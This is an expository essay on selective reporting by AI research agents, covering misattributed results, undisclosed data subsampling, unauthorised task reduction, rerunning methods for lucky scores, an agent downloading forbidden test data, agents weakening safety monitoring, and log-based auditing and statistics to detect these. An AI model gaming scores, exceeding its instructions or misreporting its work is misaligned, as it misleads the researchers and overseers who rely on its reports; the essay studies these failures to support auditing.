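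Project length did not predict whether a paper passed the integrity check once *Beyond fabrication* accounted for which agent wrote the paper and which problem it was working on. The median paper that passed took 2.3 hours to produce, and the median failure took 9.2 hours. The slower agents were less reliable, but they were no less reliable on their long projects than on their short ones. This gives no support to the idea that longer projects produce worse mismatches because the agent loses sight of its early runs as the text accumulates.

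At least one company's newer model did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check on four submissions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 passed on none. These rates will probably soon be out of date, but the kinds of error may last longer.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* tested by hand whether agents had invented the unsupported numbers in their papers. Its two annotators searched the agents' own result files for 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. They set aside 45 that turned out to be settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the result that the agent's paper described.

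That left 53 unsupported numbers. Of these, 47 were misattributed, meaning the agent had produced the number but it came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one named. The other six did not appear as results anywhere in the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them while writing and never saved them. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. With a correction for this, misattribution accounts for an estimated 81% of unsupported numbers. The same correction implies that roughly a quarter to a third of all the results in these papers lacked proper support.

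The mistakes fall into recognisable patterns:

- A paper credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992, a score that the files record for the baseline.
- A paper gave an average error over three seeds, but the value belonged to a single seed or to a different measure of error.
- A paper reported a standard deviation from one experiment as the error of another.
- A paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit grew, and the only matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

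This is selective reporting only if the result influenced the mistake. An agent that presents its best seed as the average misleads readers in the same way as p-hacking, even if it didn't mean to, but a stray timer reading doesn't systematically make results look better. The annotators recorded where each number came from but not whether it made the paper look better, so the study cannot show whether the errors tend to favor success. If they don't, they add noise to the literature without exaggerating its findings, which is the main harm of the human file drawer. The files are public, so someone could check by comparing the 47 numbers with the correct ones.

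The finding weakens the common description of these agents as fabricators. MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, but a verdict on a whole paper cannot distinguish an invented number from a misplaced one. The difference matters because developers could prevent most of the errors the annotators found by having agents copy numbers and their labels directly from the result files, whereas agents that invent results would need closer monitoring.

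### Gaps in coverage

Agents also fail to say that they did less than they were asked to do. In a September 2026 study of overclaiming, agents almost never disclosed gaps in a review delegated to them. In research, such gaps can be harder to see because the agent may not have noticed them.

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two settings each. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families at only one of the settings. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, though four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this figure in later reviews of its own work.

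Nobody had seen the results of those four experiments, so the results cannot be the reason they are missing. They resemble the economists' trials in which the intervention never took place. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found such weak checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, but noted the failure or settled for a poorer solution instead of trying to fix the problem. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

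Agents can also leave out changes they made to the data. Luo and colleagues found that the two systems they tested sometimes used only a subsample of a dataset, or substituted synthetic data of their own, without disclosing it. A reader would then assume that an accuracy figure describes the full dataset when it describes something smaller and possibly easier. The report omits a choice that the reader needed to know about, even though no result is missing.

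### Mistaking noise for progress

Some of the distortion arises before an agent writes anything. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of 119 existing agent runs and, on two of the benchmarks, compared what agents concluded from each experiment with what had happened. In one, the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to beat a record for training a small language model quickly. In the other, Chip-Bench, they optimise a hardware design that a hidden grader scores.

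On the speedrun, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had actually beaten the best result so far in that run, yet agents built on 91% of the experiments they read as improvements. Only 1% of the experiments they read as failures were really improvements, and agents built on 20% of the experiments they read as failures. An agent working like this can report everything it believes and still write a paper that overstates its results, because it has mistaken so many chance fluctuations for progress.

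In Chip-Bench, agents were again too optimistic, and only 29% of the improvements they claimed were real. But 20% of the experiments they dismissed had set a new best. Their verdicts also had little effect on what they did next, as they built on 52% of the experiments they judged to be improvements and 60% of those they judged to be failures.

The test is strict because an experiment counts as an improvement only if it beats every earlier one in the same run. An agent that reports an improvement might mean only that the result beat the starting point. That could account for some of the low percentages, but it does not explain why the two tasks differ so much.

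### Agents that report failure

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* wrote up negative results, which is evidence against a general habit of hiding failures. In the study's method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's original authors grade the agent's work. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in credits for the model and further credits for computing.

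A Nature Portfolio article about the study, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), says the system could complete hundreds of experiments within days. The system also caught fabrications of its own and did not reward hack. It had many experiments from which to pick a flattering one, but the final papers presented negative results.

The original authors still gave the papers poor overall scores, 2 and 1 out of 6, and judged that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the human researchers' own, then rejected them based on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They presented their negative findings as substantive, although the tests had too little statistical power to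 support them.

These papers may therefore have rejected promising ideas without testing them adequately. Hiding a null result leads other laboratories to waste effort on the same test, but reporting one with too much confidence could discourage them from running a better test. A journal that welcomed null results from such agents would need to check carefully that the tests had enough statistical power.

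The agents were less even-handed about criticism. They sent their drafts to several AI review tools. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, but a more lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. According to the trade publication R&D World, the agents gave that tool too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This is small-scale selective reporting of opinions about the work rather than of its results.

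### Why the direction changes

InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations used different models, which might explain why one set of agents inflated its results and the other deflated them. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour suggests that the task matters too. In InnovationEval, Sol left its reruns out of the write-up. In *Into the Unknown*, it developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its main target and did worse on all three materials Sol tried to transfer it to. Lee and colleagues criticise Sol for giving up at that point, but Sol acknowledged the failures and made them the focus of its paper.

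The shadow-evaluation researchers also repeated one of their two projects with Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. They list poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of resources and drifting from instructions, but they do not list concealment.

A plausible explanation is that InnovationEval gave the agents a score to beat. Rerunning a useless method will eventually raise a score, but it won't help answer an open question. An agent asked such a question can also finish the job by answering no. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving one model the same project both as a score to beat and as an open question, and only a few cases support it.

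A 2026 social-science study varied the instructions by telling two agents to look for confirmation. One agent changed its written verdicts more than its estimates, so its summary would have misled readers more than its numbers would. The other agent reported fewer positive results, although one might expect the instruction to produce more.

### Missing runs in place of missing studies

Franco and colleagues found a file drawer by tracing what happened to each study on a list. The same method would find no missing studies in *Into the Unknown*, because all 135 attempts ended in a submission. The benchmark ensured this by instructing agents to write a paper and restarting any agent that stopped early, for up to five rounds, until the agent judged its paper complete. Whole projects can still disappear if the people running an agent publish only some of its papers, but benchmarks that release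 every submission cannot measure that.

The omissions in these studies are mostly runs and choices within a single project, such as Sol's reruns or an undisclosed subsample, so a register of projects would not reveal them. Finding them requires comparing each report with the files and transcripts behind it.

Readers also cannot assume that the missing information is bad news. In human research it usually is, so the standard corrections shrink the published effects. That would make sense for the InnovationEval write-ups, but it would make the error worse in the shadow-evaluation papers, because those agents had already been too quick to conclude that there was nothing to find.

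## Complete run logs and what they can show

Auditors can compare an agent's report with the work behind it because an agent acts only through software. The agent must issue a command to start an experiment, and the program that executes the command can record both the command and its output in the run log. A scientist's notebook, by contrast, contains only what the scientist chose to write down.

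Laboratories run by people have no equivalent of the run log. Much of the selection in human research happens in conversation, or when someone looks at half the data and loses interest, and nobody records it. The nearest precedent is the Robot Scientist programme, which Ding and colleagues describe. It began automating experiments on yeast genes about two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls the advantage of such logging the "intrinsic auditability" of AI science, and suggests that developers may be able to store the full records at least for a time.

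### What a log has to contain

The simplest log is a list of events in time order. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that such a list is necessary but not enough. In their example, a six-hour run leaves more than 800 events, all accurate, but a reader can't tell from them which experiment a given sentence in the paper describes. They propose giving every dataset, program, result file, draft and individual claim its own identifier, and recording how each one led to the next. New events are added to the end and never overwrite old ones, so a result that the agent later drops stays in the record.

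| An auditor's question | What the log must connect | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this result come from? | The result, its code and the earlier versions it grew out of | The final method descends from a branch that had failed |
| What supports this claim? | The sentence and the exact value it relies on | The cited table contradicts the sentence |
| What accepted it? | The score and the evaluator that gave it | One unreliable evaluator decided the outcome |
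| What did the agent discard? | Each rejected candidate and the decision that rejected it | Negative results have disappeared |

Yin and colleagues did not test this design. Other projects already keep discarded work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) includes a record of its own making, a tree of 94 decisions, experiments and dead ends. One dead end was a plan to raise a score to about 80% by trimming code. The score stayed at 57.5%, a null result that an ordinary paper would probably have left out. The format in *XScientist* (2026) also keeps bugs and abandoned branches, so a reader can see whether a failed baseline was silently dropped, but only if the system recorded the failure.

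A complete log should include crashed runs too. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) records every attempt in its benchmark because losing the difficult runs to software errors would make the results look better. If hard cases crash more often than easy ones, the average over completed runs will be too high.

### From the log to a verdict

Consider again the agent that tests whether deleting repeated passages from its training text makes a small language model more accurate. Suppose its paper reports an average over three random seeds. An audit would have three parts:

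1. List the runs. The auditor takes every command that started an experiment and notes whether the run finished and what it produced. The agent's own summary is no substitute, since Fable 5's completion check missed four planned experiments.
2. Match each reported number to its run. This means finding the result file, and confirming that it describes the same method, data and measure as the sentence in the paper.
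3. Find what the agent left out. The auditor removes the reported runs from the list and asks why each of the others is missing. Some will have crashed, some will belong to abandoned ideas, and some may be the same experiment with a lower score.

A complete run log lets readers calculate how likely a paper's selection of runs would be if it had nothing to do with their scores. Suppose the log contains 12 finished runs that differ only in their seeds, and the paper averages the three with the highest scores. There are 220 ways to choose three runs from 12, so a choice unrelated to the scores would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking exactly the top three. Nobody could calculate this from the paper alone. The calculation does not apply to runs of successive versions of a method, because later versions should score higher and there is nothing wrong with reporting the last one.

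Real logs are too long for most people to audit by hand. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI researchers mark violations of research integrity in 60 logs that averaged 797 steps, then built an automated auditor and compared its findings with the researchers'. In the auditor, one model reads the log in segments and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, constraints and results, so that it can compare a claim near the end with a number from the beginning. It proposes violations and cites the lines that support them. A second model checks each proposal, then searches the whole log for anything the first one missed. An ordinary program ensures that the models skip no segment and that the evidence they cite exists.

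The auditor found 83% of the violations that the researchers had marked, and 87% of its findings matched a marked violation. Without the second model's search for omissions, it found only 39% of the marked violations. When Siow and colleagues replaced the second model with a weaker one from the same company, the share found fell by 29 points, so a good log is less useful when the auditor is weaker.

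### The same audit with and without logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults. They assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, from projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The faults were choosing flattering benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of accuracy, and post-hoc selection. Some faults, including data leakage, were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the code and logs to match. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each case for the fault, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

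| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults detected, paper alone → with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone → with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
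| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor was right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. With the logs and code as well, it was right in about three cases out of four. Because the experiment added both at once, it cannot separate their effects, although Luo and colleagues think that code helped most with implementation problems such as leakage.

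Post-hoc selection is the fault closest to the file drawer. Access to the logs doubled the detection rate for this fault but did not reduce false alarms. One possible reason is that honest projects also contain many unreported runs, so an auditor that sees forty runs and one reported result will be suspicious whether or not the agent chose that result for its score.

### How many flagged papers are guilty

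Half the papers in this experiment were guilty, which makes the auditor look more useful than it would be where guilt is rarer. If g is the share of papers that are guilty, t the share of guilty papers the auditor detects, and f the share of innocent papers it flags by mistake, then

Pr(guilty | flagged) = g × t / (g × t + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose that one paper in ten is guilty of post-hoc selection, and that a journal audits 1,000 papers.

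| | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty papers flagged (of 100) | 32 | 67 |
| Innocent papers flagged (of 900) | 225 | 243 |
| Share of flagged papers that are guilty | 12% | 22% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are guilty | 9% | 5% |

Even with logs, nearly four in five flagged papers are innocent. A journal that rejected flagged papers would mostly punish honest work. Without logs, the flag is hardly better than picking papers at random, which would find a guilty one 10% of the time.

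Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more guilty papers. An auditor that detected every guilty paper but flagged 27% of the innocent ones would be right in 29% of its accusations. An auditor that kept the current 67% detection rate but halved the false alarms would be right in 36% of them.

The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption, and it is surely too low for some systems. When Siow and colleagues ran their auditor on 300 further logs, it reported at least one violation in 299 of them and an average of 13 per log. Their list of violations is much broader than post-hoc selection and includes bad citations and inflated claims of novelty. But if half of all papers involved post-hoc selection, 71% of the flags in Luo and colleagues' audit would be correct. Where a system's built-in selection rule uses test scores, an auditor would learn more from reading the rule than from judging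 the system's papers one at a time.

### Better auditors and better records

Auditors have improved since then. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves each step with its code and results. They took 50 claims from its final report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. Sol's F1 score, which equals 1 when an auditor finds every error and flags nothing else, was 0.965 with the saved records and 0.268 with the report alone. If Sol made equal numbers of misses and false alarms with the records, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the unaltered claims. With the same error rates, about three quarters of its flags would be correct even if only one claim in ten were false.

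Altered numbers are easier to detect from a complete run log than selective reporting is. An auditor can look up an altered number and see that it conflicts with the log. When an agent reports only the best of forty runs, the same check finds no conflict, because the agent did obtain that score.

The researchers repeated the test on logs from two other systems, where the auditors did worse because the evidence was harder to find. One altered report inflated a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only referred readers to another file. Another alteration removed a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the log, scattered across several experiments. Of the examples Queen and colleagues describe, this one most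 resembles an agent concealing its own selection.

They also gave eight people an hour each to find errors planted in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and only one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the full records and an AI agent to search them, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. The groups were tiny. The second group also had both more information and an assistant, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

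The records were also useful outside the planted tests. An audit found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data during one project, against its instructions, and identified the round when it did so. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round five, blocked access to the data and continued from there, which a human team could not have done because its members would still know what they had seen.

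### Why finding the number is not enough

A text search is not enough to match reported numbers to runs, because it cannot distinguish between identical values from different experiments or measures. *Beyond fabrication* tested a check that accepts a reported number if the same value appears anywhere in the agent's result files. The check accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that human annotators had judged unsupported. Most unsupported numbers in these papers are misattributed, so they do appear in the files, but under another experiment or measure. The files are also so large that almost any value appears somewhere in them. When the researchers searched for values they had deliberately made wrong, 88% matched an entry.

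The researchers therefore built a checker that asks whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. It collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It excludes the paper itself, the agent's notes and code, and large blocks of raw data.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(distinct words in both contexts combined) × √(distinct words in the paper's context). The best entry must score at least 0.12.
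3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which keep the same surrounding words but change the number slightly. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

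In the labelled sample, the checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators could trace 78 of them (92%) to the right result. However, it certifies only about 23% of all the results in these papers. The annotators could also trace 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify, so a number without a certificate is not necessarily wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole claims: a missing record makes a claim impossible to verify, but does not show that it is wrong.

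A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. On numbers not used to tune either method, the two together accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Using both and sending any disagreements to a person seems sensible.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, although the benchmark's own judge had rated Opus almost as highly as Sol. The judge examined only two or three traceability questions per paper, so it may have checked little beyond the headline figures.

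All of this concerns where a number came from. If an agent ran 40 seeds, picked the best result and labelled it correctly, it would get its certificate, and an auditor would still need the list of runs to find the other 39. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes a standard with the same limitation. It requires every reported number to trace to a recorded output, whether a person or a machine wrote the paper.

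### Gates that block unsupported claims

Developers can also run checks before a claim enters the report. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, placed one gate before each experiment and one after it. At the approval gate, the agent must name the run, the files it will produce and the measures that will count as evidence, and the gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". At the verification gate, the software checks the experiment-tracking system to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that the files the agent named are there. It checks the measured values only if the agent's plan called for them. A claim that fails cannot enter the report.

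Chen tried this on eight small machine-learning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Without gates, the system claimed success on all eight tasks and had verifiable evidence for none. The rate of false claims fell from 100% to 25% with the verification gate alone, and to zero with the approval gate added. The 25% figure is misleading, because Chen reports that the verification gate did block the two claims it counts, but only after the computer time had been spent. The approval gate therefore saved computer time but did not stop any further false claims. Chen ran each task only once per system. Using both gates increased the total running time from 24 minutes to 26.

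These gates stop an agent from reporting experiments that never finished, but they do little about selection because they check one run at a time. The best of forty runs still has a valid identifier, a finished status and all its files. A gate could even make selection worse. If a measured value falls outside the range in the plan, EviBound sends the plan back for revision and another attempt. This is harmless when the range only rules out impossible values, as in Chen's example. But if the range described the result someone hoped for, the gate would select for that result. To prevent selective reporting, a gate would have to compare the number of runs reported in the paper with the number in the log.

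Siow and colleagues tried continuous supervision instead. A model read the log while the agent worked, flagged violations to the agent, and kept the session open until it had reviewed everything. Across 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end was 14.9 without supervision and 9.4 with it. The supervising model was also part of the auditor that counted the violations, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's particular criteria.

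### What a log can miss

Many logs are incomplete even when someone has asked for them, as were the records for 128 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. The task left much of the record-keeping to the agents, and it would be safer for the surrounding software to do it automatically. Readers also can't infer much about the number of runs from the number of recorded steps, because this software divides work into steps differently across systems. The median number of steps was 4,409 for the agent running on Kimi K3 and 261 for the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the DeepSeek agent took longer than any other.

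Size is a problem for automated checkers as well as people. The checker from *Beyond fabrication* could not process 33 of the 135 submissions, nearly all because their files were too large for its time or storage limits.

A log also covers only the work done in the system that keeps it. Someone could run the same project in two places and release only the log of the run that succeeded, and that log would look complete. A log can also miss people's influence on a project. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research system for four-legged robots. The system saves all its internal exchanges, but not conversations with collaborators or the interviews that taught it what one researcher considers a good experiment.

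A complete log of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. If an agent writes "this looks like a bug" and reruns an experiment after a disappointing result, it may have found a bug, or the result alone may have prompted the rerun. The agent's written reasoning can help, as when Fable 5 described its own reruns as fishing, but a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its decision. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not catch misuse that leaves no trace in the logs.

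The log should be stored where the agent cannot alter it, because agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in two cases that the company disclosed in October 2026. Logs can contain patient data, unpublished ideas or a company's code, and whoever controls a log may have good or bad reasons to keep it confidential.

### Peer review and shared code

Peer reviewers usually see the manuscript and sometimes the code. Automated checks of human papers have had to rely on the same material. The program statcheck, for example, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. *Beyond fabrication* notes that about half the papers in a large sample had at least one inconsistency of this kind. A selectively reported result passes this check because its numbers are consistent with each other.

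Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. The case for this is strong, since their auditor did no better than chance without the logs and code. The extra work is not much of an objection if machines read them. The 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to grade four times each. A flag that is right 22% of the time should lead to questions rather than rejection, but the questions can be precise. A reviewer can ask why the paper leaves out nine runs of the same experiment, and the authors can answer by pointing to a crash or a bug in the log. Reviewers of human research can seldom ask anything so specific, because they don't know which experiments the researchers ran.

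Sharing code and data counters selective reporting only when the release includes the results of every run. If an agent publishes only its best seed and the code that used it, anyone who runs the code will get the same favorable result. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who had only the paper and code found almost none of the planted errors. Releasing every run would be a heavy burden for a human laboratory with years of notebooks, but an agent's files already exist, so someone only has to keep them and let others see them.

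## How the number of experiments changes the statistics

A reader can count the runs from a complete run log. Statisticians developed their methods for dealing with unreported results when a study took months, and several of those methods are misleading when an experiment takes minutes.

### Fail-safe N at ten minutes a run

Rosenthal's fail-safe N, the number of hidden null studies that would cancel a published body of evidence, uses Z scores. A Z score gives a study's result as a number of standard deviations above what "no effect" predicts. A score above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level if only effects in the predicted direction count. To combine several studies, Rosenthal added their Z scores and divided by the square root of the number of studies. Hidden studies that average zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies, so the combined score falls. It reaches 1.645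 when the number of hidden studies is

fail-safe N = (sum of the Z scores)² / 2.706 − k

where k is the number of published studies and 2.706 is 1.645 squared. The rule of thumb from *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* is that a finding is safe if this number exceeds 5k + 10.

Suppose ten published studies have an average Z of 2. The sum is 20, its square divided by 2.706 is about 148, and subtracting the ten published studies leaves 138. This exceeds the tolerance of 60, so the finding looks safe. If each study takes a team three months, 138 of them represent more than 34 years of work, and a reader can reasonably doubt that they exist. But an agent whose runs take ten minutes can do 144 a day. A hundred such agents would need less than five days to run the 65,122 hidden studies that Rosenthal and Rubin thought unlikely. The tolerance of 5k + 10 doesn't account for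 how quickly agents can run studies.

The formula also wrongly assumes that hidden studies have an average Z of zero, as Scargle (1999) points out in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*. If an effect doesn't exist and journals publonly the top 5% of results, the hidden 95% have an average Z of −0.1085, so each hidden study lowers the sum slightly on average. In the ten-study example, 59 hidden studies would be enough to cancel the finding, which is just below the tolerance.

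The error gets worse as the published literature grows. In Scargle's example, researchers carry out 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist and publish the 50 best, which have an average Z of 2.06. The fail-safe N formula implies that about 3,880 hidden studies would be needed to cancel them, far above the tolerance of 260, yet the 950 unpublished studies fully account for the result. Fail-safe N rises with the square of the number of published studies, while the number of failures behind each published fluke stays at 19. An agent could therefore pass the test more easily by publishing more flukes.

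### Who can afford a file drawer

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, develop Simonsohn's argument that p-hacking matters more than leaving whole studies unpublished. Most published psychology experiments had low power and should have failed, yet nearly all reported success. The file drawer could explain this only if researchers ran one planned analysis per study and abandoned the study if it failed. Nelson and his co-authors find this implausible, because someone who has put months into a study will reanalyze the data, perhaps without the outliers or within a subgroup. They conclude that file drawers contain mostly failed analyses of published studies.

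They support this with a calculation. Suppose a researcher wants four significant results for a false hypothesis, all in the predicted direction. Without p-hacking, each study has a 1 in 40 chance of producing one, so the researcher needs 160 studies on average. Four common forms of p-hacking, such as adding participants after a first look or dropping one of three conditions, together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%, which reduces the average to 13 studies.

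Critics say this understates how many whole studies people discarded. Replication Index's *When DataColada kissed Fiske's ass to publish in Annual Review of Psychology*, a hostile blog post, cites a survey in which leaving out failed studies was the third most common questionable practice. It also quotes the psychologists Gilbert and Wilson, who said they had left out preliminary studies that showed nothing interesting. The TESS studies that were never written up are further evidence that people abandon whole studies. High costs probably limited how many studies people discarded, but people still discarded some.

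That limit has largely gone for agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost of one agent, including computing, at about $22 an hour, so 160 half-hour runs would cost $1,760, and two agents could finish them in 40 hours. P-hacking would still be about twelve times cheaper, so this part of Nelson and colleagues' argument still holds, but an agent can do both at these prices. The agents in InnovationEval did something very similar to repeating one study until it worked, which Gilbert and Wilson called clearly unethical and insisted they had not done.

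The cost argument still holds where experiments are expensive. An agent that needs patients, laboratory animals or a month on a large computing cluster has as much reason as a human scientist to get something out of every study.

### The best of many useless runs

Suppose an agent tries several changes to a model, and none has any effect. Scores still vary with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the agent reports the best run, the expected gain depends only on the amount of noise and the number of runs.

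| Runs tried | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Apparent gain with seed noise of 0.5 points | p-value if this were the only run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | 0.0006 |

The best of 100 useless runs has about a 46% chance of showing a gain of at least 1.25 points, but a reader who sees only that run would take such a gain to be strong evidence.

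The lead grows slowly, by less than one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in runs, so a rough run count is enough to estimate the bias. The expected lead is 2.51 standard deviations for 100 runs and 2.75 for 200, so mistaking one count for the other changes the estimate only slightly. The error can be much larger if the reader doesn't know whether the agent made one run or 100.

In a real search, some changes do help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse this case. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and independent measurement noise has standard deviation e, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

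s² / (s² + e²)

When the two are equal, half the lead is real, and when the candidates hardly differ, almost none of it is. A wider search can therefore both find a better method and exaggerate its benefit.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions in a loop. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop chose between versions using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. A log of steadily rising scores is therefore poor evidence that a system is improving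 when each score is based on a few questions.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two Anthropic studies show how the winners of real searches performed on new tests. In the earlier study, from April 2026, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

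In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation of models. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was as low as about ten for the whole project. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued the behaviour.

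The researchers then applied two of the best methods to mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used in their search. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

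Lucky seeds cannot explain a score of 0.94 on a new dataset, so the top method was a real advance. The weaker coding result is harder to interpret, because selection may have inflated the original score, but coding problems also differ from the chat data on which the agents developed the method. Anthropic says that such agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they are given.

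In the later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours and tried between 44 and 221 methods. Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The language model cost roughly $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Excluding graphics processors, that is at most about $960 per problem, or about $6 per method if the agents tried 150.

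On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues say that this kind of figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But noise alone could produce a lead of 82 points only if individual scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points, which is implausible. The bias matters more for close comparisons, such as between the best method and the runner-up.

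The number of experiments also affects the comparison with people. Only six human ideas were tested on deception, and none of the researchers could revise their idea after seeing a score. If human and agent ideas came from the same distribution, the best of 150 agent ideas would on average beat the best of six human ideas by about 1.4 standard deviations. Some of that advantage would be real, since more attempts do turn up better ideas, but it would not show that the typical agent idea is better.

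Chen and colleagues checked the results on data not used in the search. On a hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. They then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations. These methods beat the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison, and the gains on the hidden benchmark carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The Petri scores are the evidence least biased by selection that the methods worked, because they were not used to choose any method.

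A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well.

Agents run fewer experiments when each one takes more resources. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than those in the main experiment. Sonnet 5 tested just over 50 solutions in 60 hours.

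### Corrections that use the run count

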